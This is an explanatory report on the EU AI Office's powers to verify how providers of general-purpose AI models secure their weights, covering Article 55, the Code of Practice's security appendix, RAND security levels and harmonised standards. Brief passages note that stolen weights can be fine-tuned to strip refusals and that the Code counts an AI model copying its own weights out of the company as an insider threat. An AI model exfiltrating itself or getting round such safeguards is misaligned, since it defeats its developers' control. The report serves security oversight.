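# The EU AI Office's powers to verify how general-purpose AI providers secure their models

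## What must AI model providers protect, and what is the AI Office's role?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can handle many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider under the Act. Providers of the most capable models must protect them against theft and unauthorised access. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

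Security is harder to supervise than some other duties in the same part of the Act, such as publishing a summary of the training data, which produces a document that anyone can read and criticise. Outsiders can see very little of a provider's security, and may not be able to tell whether it is good or bad until somebody breaks in. Even then, a theft may go unnoticed, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An official who wants to know how well a provider guards its models will therefore start with the provider's own account, and can go further only as far as the powers in the Act allow.

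### What a thief would take

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. They start out random, so the model at first produces gibberish. During training, a program feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. It repeats this over trillions of words, on thousands of specialised chips, for weeks or months. By the end, nearly everything the model has learned is in the weights. The software that runs them is short by comparison, and much of it is standard.

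A very expensive training run produces a set of files that people can copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

When a provider keeps a model closed, customers never receive its weights. They send requests over the internet to the provider's servers, which run the model and return its answers. The provider can therefore check who is asking, filter dangerous requests, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. None of these controls apply to a thief who runs a copy on other machines, and the provider cannot recall the copy. The copy does keep the model's training to refuse certain requests, because the effects of that training are stored in the weights. But anyone who holds the weights can remove most refusals with a modest amount of extra training on examples of compliance, at a tiny fraction of the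 original training cost.

Running a model of this size takes servers with expensive chips, so a stolen copy is worth less to a lone hobbyist than to a state or a well-funded criminal group, which are also the hardest attackers to keep out.

A provider's unpublished algorithms are also worth stealing, especially its methods for training models efficiently, because they would help a rival build a comparable model without access to the original. Training data is similarly valuable to a thief, and a saboteur who can alter it before training can plant behaviour in the finished model. Servers need protection too, because a model's weights must be in a machine's working memory, normally in readable form, whenever the model answers a question. An intruder who controls the machine can therefore usually obtain the weights.

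### A duty one line long

Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (quoted from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 55*). The provision does not define "adequate", list any measures, or specify the kind of attacker the protection must withstand.

Recital 115 gives some of the detail. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties on their own. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 115*, protection should last for the model's entire life cycle and take account of accidental leakage, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. These risks include an engineer leaving a storage folder open to the internet, an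 employee publishing the weights because they believe it is right, and a user persuading a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, even though the model isn't leaked or stolen in that last case.

The recital also names the assets (weights, algorithms, servers and data sets) and some ways to secure them: operational security, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and controls on digital and physical access. It says only that protection "could be facilitated" by these means, as far as they are "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved", so a provider that skipped one of them would not have broken the law for that reason alone. The Commission would have to show that the protection as a whole was inadequate, which requires facts about the provider's systems and criteria for judging them. The closest thing to such criteria at present is the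 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 (the Code), a voluntary way for providers to show compliance.

Article 55 binds only the providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale through the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, the inquiry starts with training computation, because the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class when its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

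The AI Act's cybersecurity duty applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission's overview *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* lists it with their duties to notify the Commission, manage risks and report incidents. The duties it lists for every provider are to draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. If someone stole the weights of a model without systemic risk, its provider would not be in breach of Article 55, though it might be in breach of data protection law or a customer contract. A provider of a model with systemic risk cannot avoid the duty by selling the model only as a component, because the European Commission's text of *Recital 114* applies the requirement equally to standalone models and to those inside an AI system or a product.

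### An office inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. Article 88, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules on these models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Act defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission, so the Commission makes the formal decisions, including fines. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the Act, but they cannot enforce these duties themselves and can only ask the Commission to act against a model's provider. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, regards this centralisation as an advantage over the EU's data protection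 law, where dividing enforcement among 27 national authorities has slowed it.

The AI Office promotes the European AI industry as well as supervising model providers. The European Commission's page *European AI Office* lists six units, including one for AI safety and one for regulation and compliance. The others cover areas such as robotics, innovation policy and AI in health. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigns for active enforcement, estimated that about 35 staff actually work on enforcement. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

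It is harder to say how many of these people could judge a security claim. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity", as reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Such a team can read a provider's security documents critically, but testing a well-defended data centre by attacking it takes different skills, which few people anywhere practise.

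Besides getting information from providers, the AI Office runs a whistleblower channel, which the European Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes as a secure way for people who work with providers to report possible violations. This could matter a good deal for security, since employees are often the first to know that a policy is not being followed.

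### The duty came a year before the powers

Because the Act applies in stages, providers had a duty to secure their models for a year before the Commission could enforce it. The duty is in Article 55, part of Chapter V, which applied from 2 August 2025, according to Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 113*. The Commission's investigative powers are in Chapter IX, which applied from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The chapter on penalties took effect before that date, except for the article on fines for model providers.

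During that year, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that these dialogues are still its first choice, with formal powers for when they are not enough. The AI Office used these powers to send its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's report *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity among the subjects of the requests.

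According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. This exception matters less over time because developers replace their models quickly, but replacing a model does not make its weights harmless.

The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change the duties of model providers or the Commission's powers over them, as Wilson Sonsini confirm. High-risk systems are applications in sensitive settings, such as some biometric systems, and are distinct from the general-purpose models they may be built on. The EU delayed their requirements because the technical standards and national authorities on which those rules depend were late. The requirements now apply from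 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a regulated product such as a medical device.

The same regulation added to the AI Office's workload by having it supervise many AI systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's developer, as well as AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. In a recital, the European Parliament and Council urge the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent expert staff for this work, but they do not specify an amount.

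### From asking to trying the lock

The Commission has four main powers over model providers. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 91* lets it send a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, and require access to the model to do so. *Article 93* lets it request measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. Under *Article 101* it can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

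How much the AI Office learns about a provider's security depends on how it uses its powers. There are three grades of verification: collecting a statement, checking it against records, and testing the safeguard itself. For example, a company that insures houses against burglary can ask the owner whether the house has a working alarm and file the answer, check that answer against the installer's invoice and the maintenance log, or send someone to open a window at night and listen for the alarm.

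Suppose a provider states that only forty employees can access the weights of its newest model. The AI Office collects the statement by putting it on file. It checks the statement by obtaining the access logs and the list of accounts and counting how many employees have access, and it may find fifty-five. Specialists test the statement by logging in to the account of an employee who is not among the forty and trying to copy the weights.

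Collecting information from a provider works only if the provider is honest and right about its own systems. The threat of a fine for misleading answers helps with honesty, and perhaps with carelessness, but it does little about flaws that nobody at the company has noticed, which are the common case in security. Checking the provider's answers against its records can reveal contradictions, but the records come from the provider and show only what someone set them up to record, so they will miss an intruder who used an unlogged route. Testing the defences can find unnoticed flaws, but it is slow, expensive and somewhat dangerous, because it means letting outsiders near the models that need protection. A failed attack also shows only that this team did not get in by the routes it tried in the time it had.

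With a request for information, the AI Office can collect information and, if it asks for the right records, check it. Testing requires access to working systems, which a provider might grant voluntarily but which the Commission can demand only through a model evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to access a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. But this access is for evaluating the model, and it is not obvious that trying to break into the building where the model is hosted counts as evaluating it.

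## How much security does the Code of Practice ask for?

Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which spells out the duty in Article 55(1)(d) for providers that choose to sign it. Its security rules are in Commitment 6 of the Safety and Security chapter and in an appendix of 25 measures.

In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure, so that the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release are acceptable. The words "adequate" and "acceptable" give an official little basis for checking compliance. "Adequate" comes from the Act, and each signatory writes its own criteria for "acceptable" in its Framework, its general description of how it manages systemic risk. The measures under this commitment are more definite. They require the signatory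 to name the attackers it defends against (Measure 6.1) and then protect its models against them (Measure 6.2).

### Which attackers count

Under the Code, a signatory's Security Goal states which attackers its security measures are meant to stop. A signatory can set the goal as high as it likes, but it must cover at least outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any "other expected threat actors".

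In the glossary, the outsiders are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the company. This description follows, almost word for word, a category of attacker in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, sorted attackers into five categories, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations, and defined a security level to match each. Keeping out the third category, the ten professionals with a million dollars, requires security level 3 (SL3).

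Insiders are people or AI systems with access to sensitive resources. The definition covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and people who cause leaks by accident. It also covers an AI model that copies its own weights out of the company.

The Code does not name states as attackers. The Security Goal covers government hackers only if the signatory counts them among the other attackers it expects, taking into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models. A government spy employed by the signatory is arguably an insider, and so part of the minimum. RAND identified about 38 ways to steal weights, of which about a dozen are probably feasible only for states. A signatory whose goal goes no further than criminal gangs could leave itself open to all of these and still meet its goal.

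The AI Office could reply that the developer of one of the world's strongest models ought to expect states to attack it. That seems right, but the Code does not specify how much state effort the model should withstand. Attempts to specify this elsewhere include *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for RAND's highest security level, meant to thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking institutions. Even so, testing whether a developer meets that level would be hard, because RAND assumes that states have methods still unknown to security experts, and a test team cannot try methods it doesn't know about.

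### What the appendix lists

Each of the 25 measures in the appendix has an objective. For example, one is meant to prevent unauthorised copying of weights to devices the signatory does not manage. It consists of access control on every device that stores weights, with alerts when somebody copies them elsewhere. Signatories can use a different measure if it achieves the same objective, but they must justify the substitution to the AI Office. Signatories can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

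The measures on network access would be familiar to the IT department of any large company. They include multi-factor authentication, strong passwords, regular software updates, filters for phishing emails, rules on USB sticks and a guest network separate from the work network.

The Code is more specific about storing and copying weights. It asks signatories to keep an internal register of every device and location where they store weights. It also asks them to encrypt the weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security, keep the keys on a dedicated security chip, and decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, into memory that does not retain them. These measures do not protect the weights while the model is answering questions, when they are normally readable in working memory. The Code lists confidential computing for that stage, in which the processor shields part of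 the memory even from the machine's administrators and can produce a signed record of the software running there.

Staff and programs also access the weights through software interfaces. Signatories authorise only the people and programs that need access, recheck those permissions at least every six months, and review the interfaces for weaknesses. They can also limit how fast data leaves, which works because the weight files are large. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need about 230 days to copy the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model.

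To protect against insiders, the Code lists background checks on anyone who has, or might reasonably obtain, access to the weights or to the systems that control that access. It also lists training staff to recognise and report insider threats, running models in sandboxes (isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out), and checking training data for signs of tampering.

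Under the Code's only physical security measure, signatories restrict entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to the people who need to be there, and regularly inspect the sites for unauthorised people or devices.

The last group covers assurance, or evidence that the other measures work. It includes outside security reviews, red-teaming (exercises where specialists attack the company's defences), rewards for members of the public who find flaws, integrity tests of staff, and software that detects intruders, with a team to respond to its alerts.

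### Which wordings can be tested

A competent outsider with access could verify some of these measures in an afternoon or a week, but for others could collect every relevant fact and still not know whether the signatory had done enough.

| Wording in the Code | Can it be tested? |
|---|---|
| A register of all devices and locations where weights are stored | Yes: search the company's systems for copies missing from the register |
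| Alerts in case of copying to unmanaged devices | Yes: copy a harmless decoy file under the same controls and see whether an alert arrives |
| Encryption with at least 256-bit security | Yes: inspect the settings and try to read a stored file without the key |
| Access permissions checked at least every six months | Yes: look at the dates of the checks, then look for people who should have lost access |
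| Intrusion detection on "all networks and devices" | Yes: compare the devices on the network with those the software monitors |
| "Limiting the number of people" with less restricted access to weights | Partly: anyone can count them, but the Code sets no limit |
| Confidential computing "as appropriate" | Partly: a tester can find out whether it is running, but not whether it should be |
| "Frequent" red-teaming "as appropriate" | No: the Code gives no interval |
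| An "adequate" level of protection | No: the Code gives no measure of adequacy |

The distinction between these groups is not always clear. For example, the encryption measure requires signatories to ensure that weights are "always" encrypted in transport and storage "as appropriate", so it is unclear whether a signatory may ever store them unencrypted.

The testable wordings are also in some ways the less important ones. A company could have a perfect register and perfect encryption and still lose its weights through a bribed administrator. The AI Office ultimately needs to know whether the measures together keep out the attackers in the Security Goal. For outsiders, the glossary's description comes close to a specification for a test. The signatory, or somebody else, could hire ten experienced professionals, give them several months and €1 million, and see whether they can obtain the weights.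 Success would disprove the claim to withstand such attackers, while failure would make it more believable but not prove it.

The Code does not require anyone to run this test. It requires red-teaming only as often as is "appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The same qualification applies to outside reviews, which the Code says are for validating security "if internal expertise is inadequate". The signatory first decides whether its own experts are good enough, so a company that overrates its security team may also conclude that it needs no outside review.

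### The level that disappeared

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in March 2025, four months before the final text, committed signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". It also required them to research and implement stricter measures, in line with SL4 or an equivalent, if they could reasonably foresee attackers in RAND's fourth category, which covers the routine operations of leading state agencies. The final text requires neither level. It mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that signatories can compare their measures with when they report to the AI Office.

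At the bottom of the scale, the final text still includes the ten professionals, but it describes them in the glossary instead of using a label. RAND itself wrote that the levels behind that label were "not meant to be used as a standard". The final text is easier to check in one respect. The third draft offered most of its measures as "illustrative examples", which a signatory could skip if it reached SL3 some other way. The final text makes the listed measures the default and requires signatories to justify departing from them.

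However, the AI Office lost a common standard for judging providers. RAND had published a preliminary set of measures that roughly achieve each level, so an official could have checked any provider's security against the list for SL3 and compared two providers that both claimed to meet it. The draft also tied its measures to existing technical standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which commercial auditors already use, but the final appendix names no such standards. In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules, RAND identified security requirements as one of four foundations of a working regime, along with institutional capacity, verification and enforcement. Above the Code's minimum, each signatory sets its own security requirement, and the AI Office can verify only whether the signatory meets it.

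The final text weakens the draft most on attacks by states. Under the draft, once an SL4 threat was foreseeable, the provider had to work towards a security level that somebody else had defined. Under the final text, the AI Office would first have to persuade the provider that it should expect attacks by a state, and then argue about what defending against them involves.

Why the drafters removed the level is unclear. The one industry submission considered here, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, gives little support to the idea that industry pressure was the reason. It criticised the draft as overly complex and inflexible and asked for the security commitment to be merged with others, but did not object to SL3.

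The final text is also narrower than the third draft, which protected both weights and "associated assets" (algorithmic insights, training data and training code). In the final appendix, the dedicated protections against copying cover only weights. Algorithms benefit only from the general network measures.

Measures designed for weights do not protect algorithms well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) identifies 44 ways that knowledge of algorithms can leak. Some of this knowledge fits into a short conversation or a few lines of code, so no limit on data transfer would stop it from leaking. The paper's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. The Code lists no such measure for algorithms, even though Recital 115 of the Act includes them among the assets to protect. A signatory could therefore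 implement every measure in the appendix while hundreds of its researchers knew its most valuable training methods.

### The exemption for models that open ones have overtaken

Commitment 6 exempts any model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with weights that anyone can download. This makes sense because few thieves would steal a model when they could download a better one for free. The third draft's security commitment did not include this exemption.

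The threshold rises each time a developer releases a stronger open-weight model. Any closed model inferior to the new one then becomes exempt from Commitment 6, without any decision by the AI Office.

The exemption could eventually cover most models with systemic risk. The chairs and vice-chairs responsible for the final chapter cited estimates in their statement on it that hundreds of models would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years. Most of those would presumably be weaker than the best open-weight model at the time.

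The word "inferior" is ambiguous, because a closed model might be worse than the best open-weight model at programming and better at virology. If a model has to be inferior at everything, few will qualify for the exemption for some time. If a lower average is enough, a provider could stop following the security measures for the model that is best at the most dangerous task. The chapter has a stricter test for a different exemption, where the signatory must compare scores on benchmarks of both general and risk-specific capabilities and allow a margin for uncertainty, but Commitment 6 has no equivalent. Under the chapter's rules, signatories should read it in light of its aim of mitigating systemic risk, which favours the narrower reading of the exemption.

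Still, this is one of the few claims under Commitment 6 that the AI Office could test without entering a provider's systems. If the closed model is on the market, the office can download the open one, buy access to the closed one and give both the same tasks. The main difficulty is that the closed model may refuse the dangerous tasks, which would make it look weaker than it is.

The exemption is also broader than its rationale justifies. A better free model is no help to a saboteur who wants to plant hidden behaviour in a widely used one, yet the exemption removes the check for tampered training data along with all the other security measures. But the exemption applies only to the Code. Article 55 contains nothing similar, so the provider must still protect the model adequately, and the Commission could still find that it had not.

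### Providers that have not signed

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code soon after publication. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but no Chinese developers. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, as ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Meta declined to sign.

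The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission could in principle accept that a signatory had followed the Code and still find its security inadequate. In practice, that case would be awkward to bring, at least against a signatory that had followed the Code closely.

A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duty under Article 55. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that such a provider can show compliance by other appropriate methods. The Act requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested that these providers compare their measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. It also warned that they may receive more requests for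 information and for access to their models.

The Code therefore serves as a reference point even for companies that rejected it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares companies' published safety frameworks with Measures 6.1 and 6.2 of the Code.

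But this kind of comparison depends on what the provider has chosen to write down. A provider outside the Code has not committed to stating a Security Goal, so the AI Office may have to start by asking which attackers the provider's defences are meant to stop.

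## Could European standards settle what counts as adequate security?

EU law routinely uses technical standards to make words like "adequate" measurable. The law states a broad duty, and European standards bodies write a technical document on how to meet it. Once the Commission cites that document in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, it can serve as a harmonised standard. A company that follows the standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means it is taken to meet the duties the standard covers unless somebody shows otherwise. Makers of toys and lifts have worked this way for decades, but no harmonised standard covers the security of general-purpose AI models.

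### How a standard gets its legal force

The process starts with a standardisation request, in which the Commission names the legal requirements the standard should cover. The Commission can send such requests to three bodies: CEN, CENELEC (which handles electrical standards) and ETSI (which began with telecommunications). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021 to draft standards on AI. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society, and apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings to check that drafts fit the Act, but they do not write the drafts.

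When a draft is ready, the national bodies comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* lists a second, formal vote after that, followed by publication. The Commission then reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law, and the presumption begins only when the standard's reference appears in the Official Journal.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements a standard covers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) requires CEN and CENELEC to add an annex to each standard that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists relevant requirements the standard leaves out. If a future standard on model security covered encryption and access rights but not the physical protection of data centres, a provider that followed it would still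 have to show in some other way that its data centres were secure.

### What a standard would add to the Code

The AI Act uses harmonised standards mainly for high-risk AI systems, but three provisions extend them to general-purpose models. Article 40 applies the presumption of conformity to models as well as systems. It also requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements and, "as applicable", for the obligations in Chapter V, Sections 2 and 3 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). Section 3 contains the security duty in Article 55. The words "as applicable" appear to let the Commission decide whether and when to request standards for models.

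Under Article 53(4), which applies to all providers of general-purpose models, and Article 55(2), which applies to those whose models pose systemic risk, a provider may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider that follows the standard receives a presumption of conformity, to the extent that the standard covers the obligation. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate adequate alternative means of compliance.

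The difference would matter most in a dispute. Suppose a provider has followed all 25 security measures in the Code, and a thief still copies its weights through a contractor's account. The European Commission can still find the provider's security inadequate, because adherence to the Code is not conclusive. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard with the same content, the law would presume that its security was adequate. The Commission says this shifts the burden to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity.

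The Commission would have to establish a breach before fining a provider whether or not a standard exists, but a standard would change what it has to show. Without one, it can argue from the facts of the provider's security and from what comparable companies do. With one, it must show either that the provider departed from the standard or that the standard's measures were not enough for this provider. The second argument would be awkward for the Commission because it would have approved the standard before citing it.

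European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission presents the Code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, although only standards carry a presumption of conformity. Article 55(2) also suggests that the Code is temporary. Read literally, it ends providers' right to rely on the Code once a standard is published, at least for the duties the standard covers. A signatory could presumably still present the same measures as alternative means of compliance.

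### Nobody has asked for a model security standard

The Commission's current request, from June 2025, lists cybersecurity as the eighth of ten areas of work, but it concerns only high-risk AI systems. The cybersecurity standard must cover Article 15(5), which contains the security requirement for those systems. The request as a whole supports Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, and does not mention Article 55. European Parliament Research confirms that, as of October 2026, the Commission had issued no request for general-purpose models.

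The delay seems deliberate. *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission wanted to test the Code in practice before starting on standards, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

That date is plausible given how long the high-risk standards have taken. The Commission first requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and the new one of August 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. Portail Qualité,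 a Luxembourg government site, lists it as EN 18286 and still lists the cybersecurity standard as under development.

The catalogue entry for the cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date, about three years and eight months after the first request. At the same pace, a model security standard requested at the start of 2027 would be published in the autumn of 2030, and the Commission would still have to review and cite it. The work might go faster the second time because JTC 21 now exists and has settled much of its vocabulary, but the security of very large models is a newer subject than quality management, and fewer people know it well.

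### What the draft cybersecurity standard covers

The draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. In Germany, the comment period ran until 15 July, according to the national standards body (DIN, 2026). Publication is forecast for January 2027. A delay of more than about seven weeks would push it past 28 February 2027, when the Commission's request expires, though the Commission has replaced an expiring request before.

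This standard could not also serve for Article 55, because the duty it supports protects against different things. CEN and CENELEC say the draft aims for resilience against outsiders who try to alter an AI system's "use, outputs or performance", for example by tampering with the training data of a system that screens job applicants so that it favours certain candidates. A thief who copies a model's weights does not alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

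The draft defines model theft to include both copying a model or its parameters by direct access and reconstructing the model by sending many inputs and studying the outputs. It classes both as confidentiality attacks, for which it has sections on prevention, detection, response and testing. However, a note to the definition of confidentiality attacks describes them as exploiting a system's observable outputs, responses or interfaces. That description fits reconstruction much better than theft by an intruder who takes over an administrator's account and downloads the files.

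The larger gap in prEN 18282 is its scope. The draft covers only security problems specific to AI and leaves the conventional security of the underlying computers and networks to other standards. But most of what keeps weights from being copied is conventional, such as access rights, encryption, monitoring of staff accounts and locks on doors. A company could follow every clause of the draft and still say very little about any of these measures.

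A provider of a general-purpose model could still use the draft voluntarily. CEN and CENELEC write that it can apply to AI systems outside the high-risk class, and it includes a section on threats to generative models. The provider might offer the results of applying it as evidence that it had dealt with poisoned training data, a danger the Code also covers. But the provider would get no presumption of conformity under Article 55, because CEN and CENELEC are drafting the standard in response to a request about Article 15(5).

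The draft is more useful as an indication of what European standards bodies might write about model security. Its chapter on verification and testing has sections on confidentiality testing, red-team exercises, what the attacker is assumed to know, and acceptance criteria (the results that count as a pass). The Code's security appendix has no equivalent of the section on acceptance criteria.

### Two possible shortcuts

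ETSI has already published a standard on the security of AI models, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026 as a set of baseline requirements for AI models and systems (ETSI, 2026). An ETSI magazine article describes 13 principles across five stages, from design to the end of a model's life. Because EN 304 223 addresses models directly, its subject is in one way closer to that of Article 55 than prEN 18282's is.

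EN 304 223 gives no presumption of conformity. Its entry in the catalogue of the Estonian standards body lists "None" under directives or regulations (EVS, 2025). "EN" means only that it is a European standard. To have legal effect under the Act, it would need a matching Commission request and a citation in the Official Journal. It is also a baseline standard, and a baseline that any AI developer can reasonably meet is likely to be too low for a company whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants. A provider that has not signed the Code could cite EN 304 223 as part of its alternative means of compliance, and the AI Office could ask why a provider falls short of it, but neither step would settle whether the provider's protection was adequate.

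The other shortcut is for the Commission to write the rules itself. Article 41, as adopted in 2024, allows it to establish common specifications, including for the obligations of model providers. A provider that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as under a harmonised standard, and one that does not must justify its own solutions as at least equivalent. For the AI Office this would be a stronger tool than a standard, since every provider would have to measure itself against the same text.

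But the Commission can adopt a common specification only after it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused the request, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. There must also be no prospect of citing a suitable standard within a reasonable time. The Commission has not requested a standard for Article 55, so it cannot yet use this route either. If it did make a request, it could set a short deadline. Its June 2025 request gave CEN and CENELEC ten weeks, though for work that was already under way.

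### Would a standard make security claims easier to verify?

The case for a standard is strongest where the Code gives no figure, as when it calls for "frequent" red-teaming. If a standard required an exercise every six months, an official could check compliance from the dates alone. A standard could also apply to companies that rejected the Code, and would restore the common measure the AI Office lost when the Code's drafters dropped SL3.

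The European Commission asked for the high-risk standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. A request for a model security standard would probably repeat this, which gives some reason to expect checkable wording. It is less certain that the drafters would provide it. According to its scope, prEN 18282 provides objective criteria, but it also applies its technical measures "where appropriate", and a provider may use other measures if the specified techniques are "not reasonably attainable" and it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is close to the Code's rule on substitutes. A standard with similar wording that also created a presumption of compliance would leave the AI Office worse off than it is now, because the Office would have to disprove compliance against criteria no firmer than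 the current ones.

Critics of checklists also worry that a company that gets legal protection for following a list has a reason to spend its security budget on the list, which attackers can read too. The risk depends on what the standard's clauses require. A clause requiring a particular type of encryption invites box-ticking, but one requiring the company to withstand a defined team of attackers for a defined period, observed by an outside tester, would invite much less, if any. The Commission's request describes harmonised standards as "technology-neutral and performance-based", so clauses of the second kind would fit. They would also provide the test that the Code's description of outside attackers makes possible but does not require.

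Theft by a state is harder for a standard to cover. Under the request, CEN and CENELEC must reflect the state of the art, defined as capability "accepted as good practice in technology" and not necessarily the latest experimental research. Defences against the most capable states are not yet accepted practice at AI companies, and some may still need to be invented. A standard written to this definition would therefore tend to require only what well-run companies already do. A provider that met it could claim the presumption even if a state could steal its model, unless the standard explicitly excluded such attackers. Stating that exclusion in the annex would help the AI Office a great deal, because the presumption would then not extend to protection against states, and the Commission could judge that protection on the facts.

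It also matters who writes the standard. The people who know most about securing large models mostly work for the providers or sell services to them, and would presumably be well represented in any drafting group. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* concerns a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, about the existing AI standards. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency in how these standards are developed. Standards also usually cost money, which is a small obstacle for outsiders. DIN sells the prEN 18282 draft from €149.80, whereas the Code is free. The Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest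 in disclosing harmonised standards, so people can at least request access from the Commission.

### What the presumption would leave untouched

A provider presumed to conform because it follows a standard would still be subject to supervision. Articles 91 and 92, on requests for information and model evaluations, contain no exception for such providers, so the AI Office could still demand records and the Commission could still evaluate a model. A provider would no doubt object that these steps were disproportionate when it already met the standard, which might make officials more cautious about using their powers.

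Under the EU's general regulation on standardisation, a member state or the European Parliament can also object that a harmonised standard does not fully meet the requirements it is supposed to cover. The Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's reference in the Official Journal, which also restricts or removes the presumption of conformity. This process is slow, so it would not help much in the weeks after a new attack method became known.

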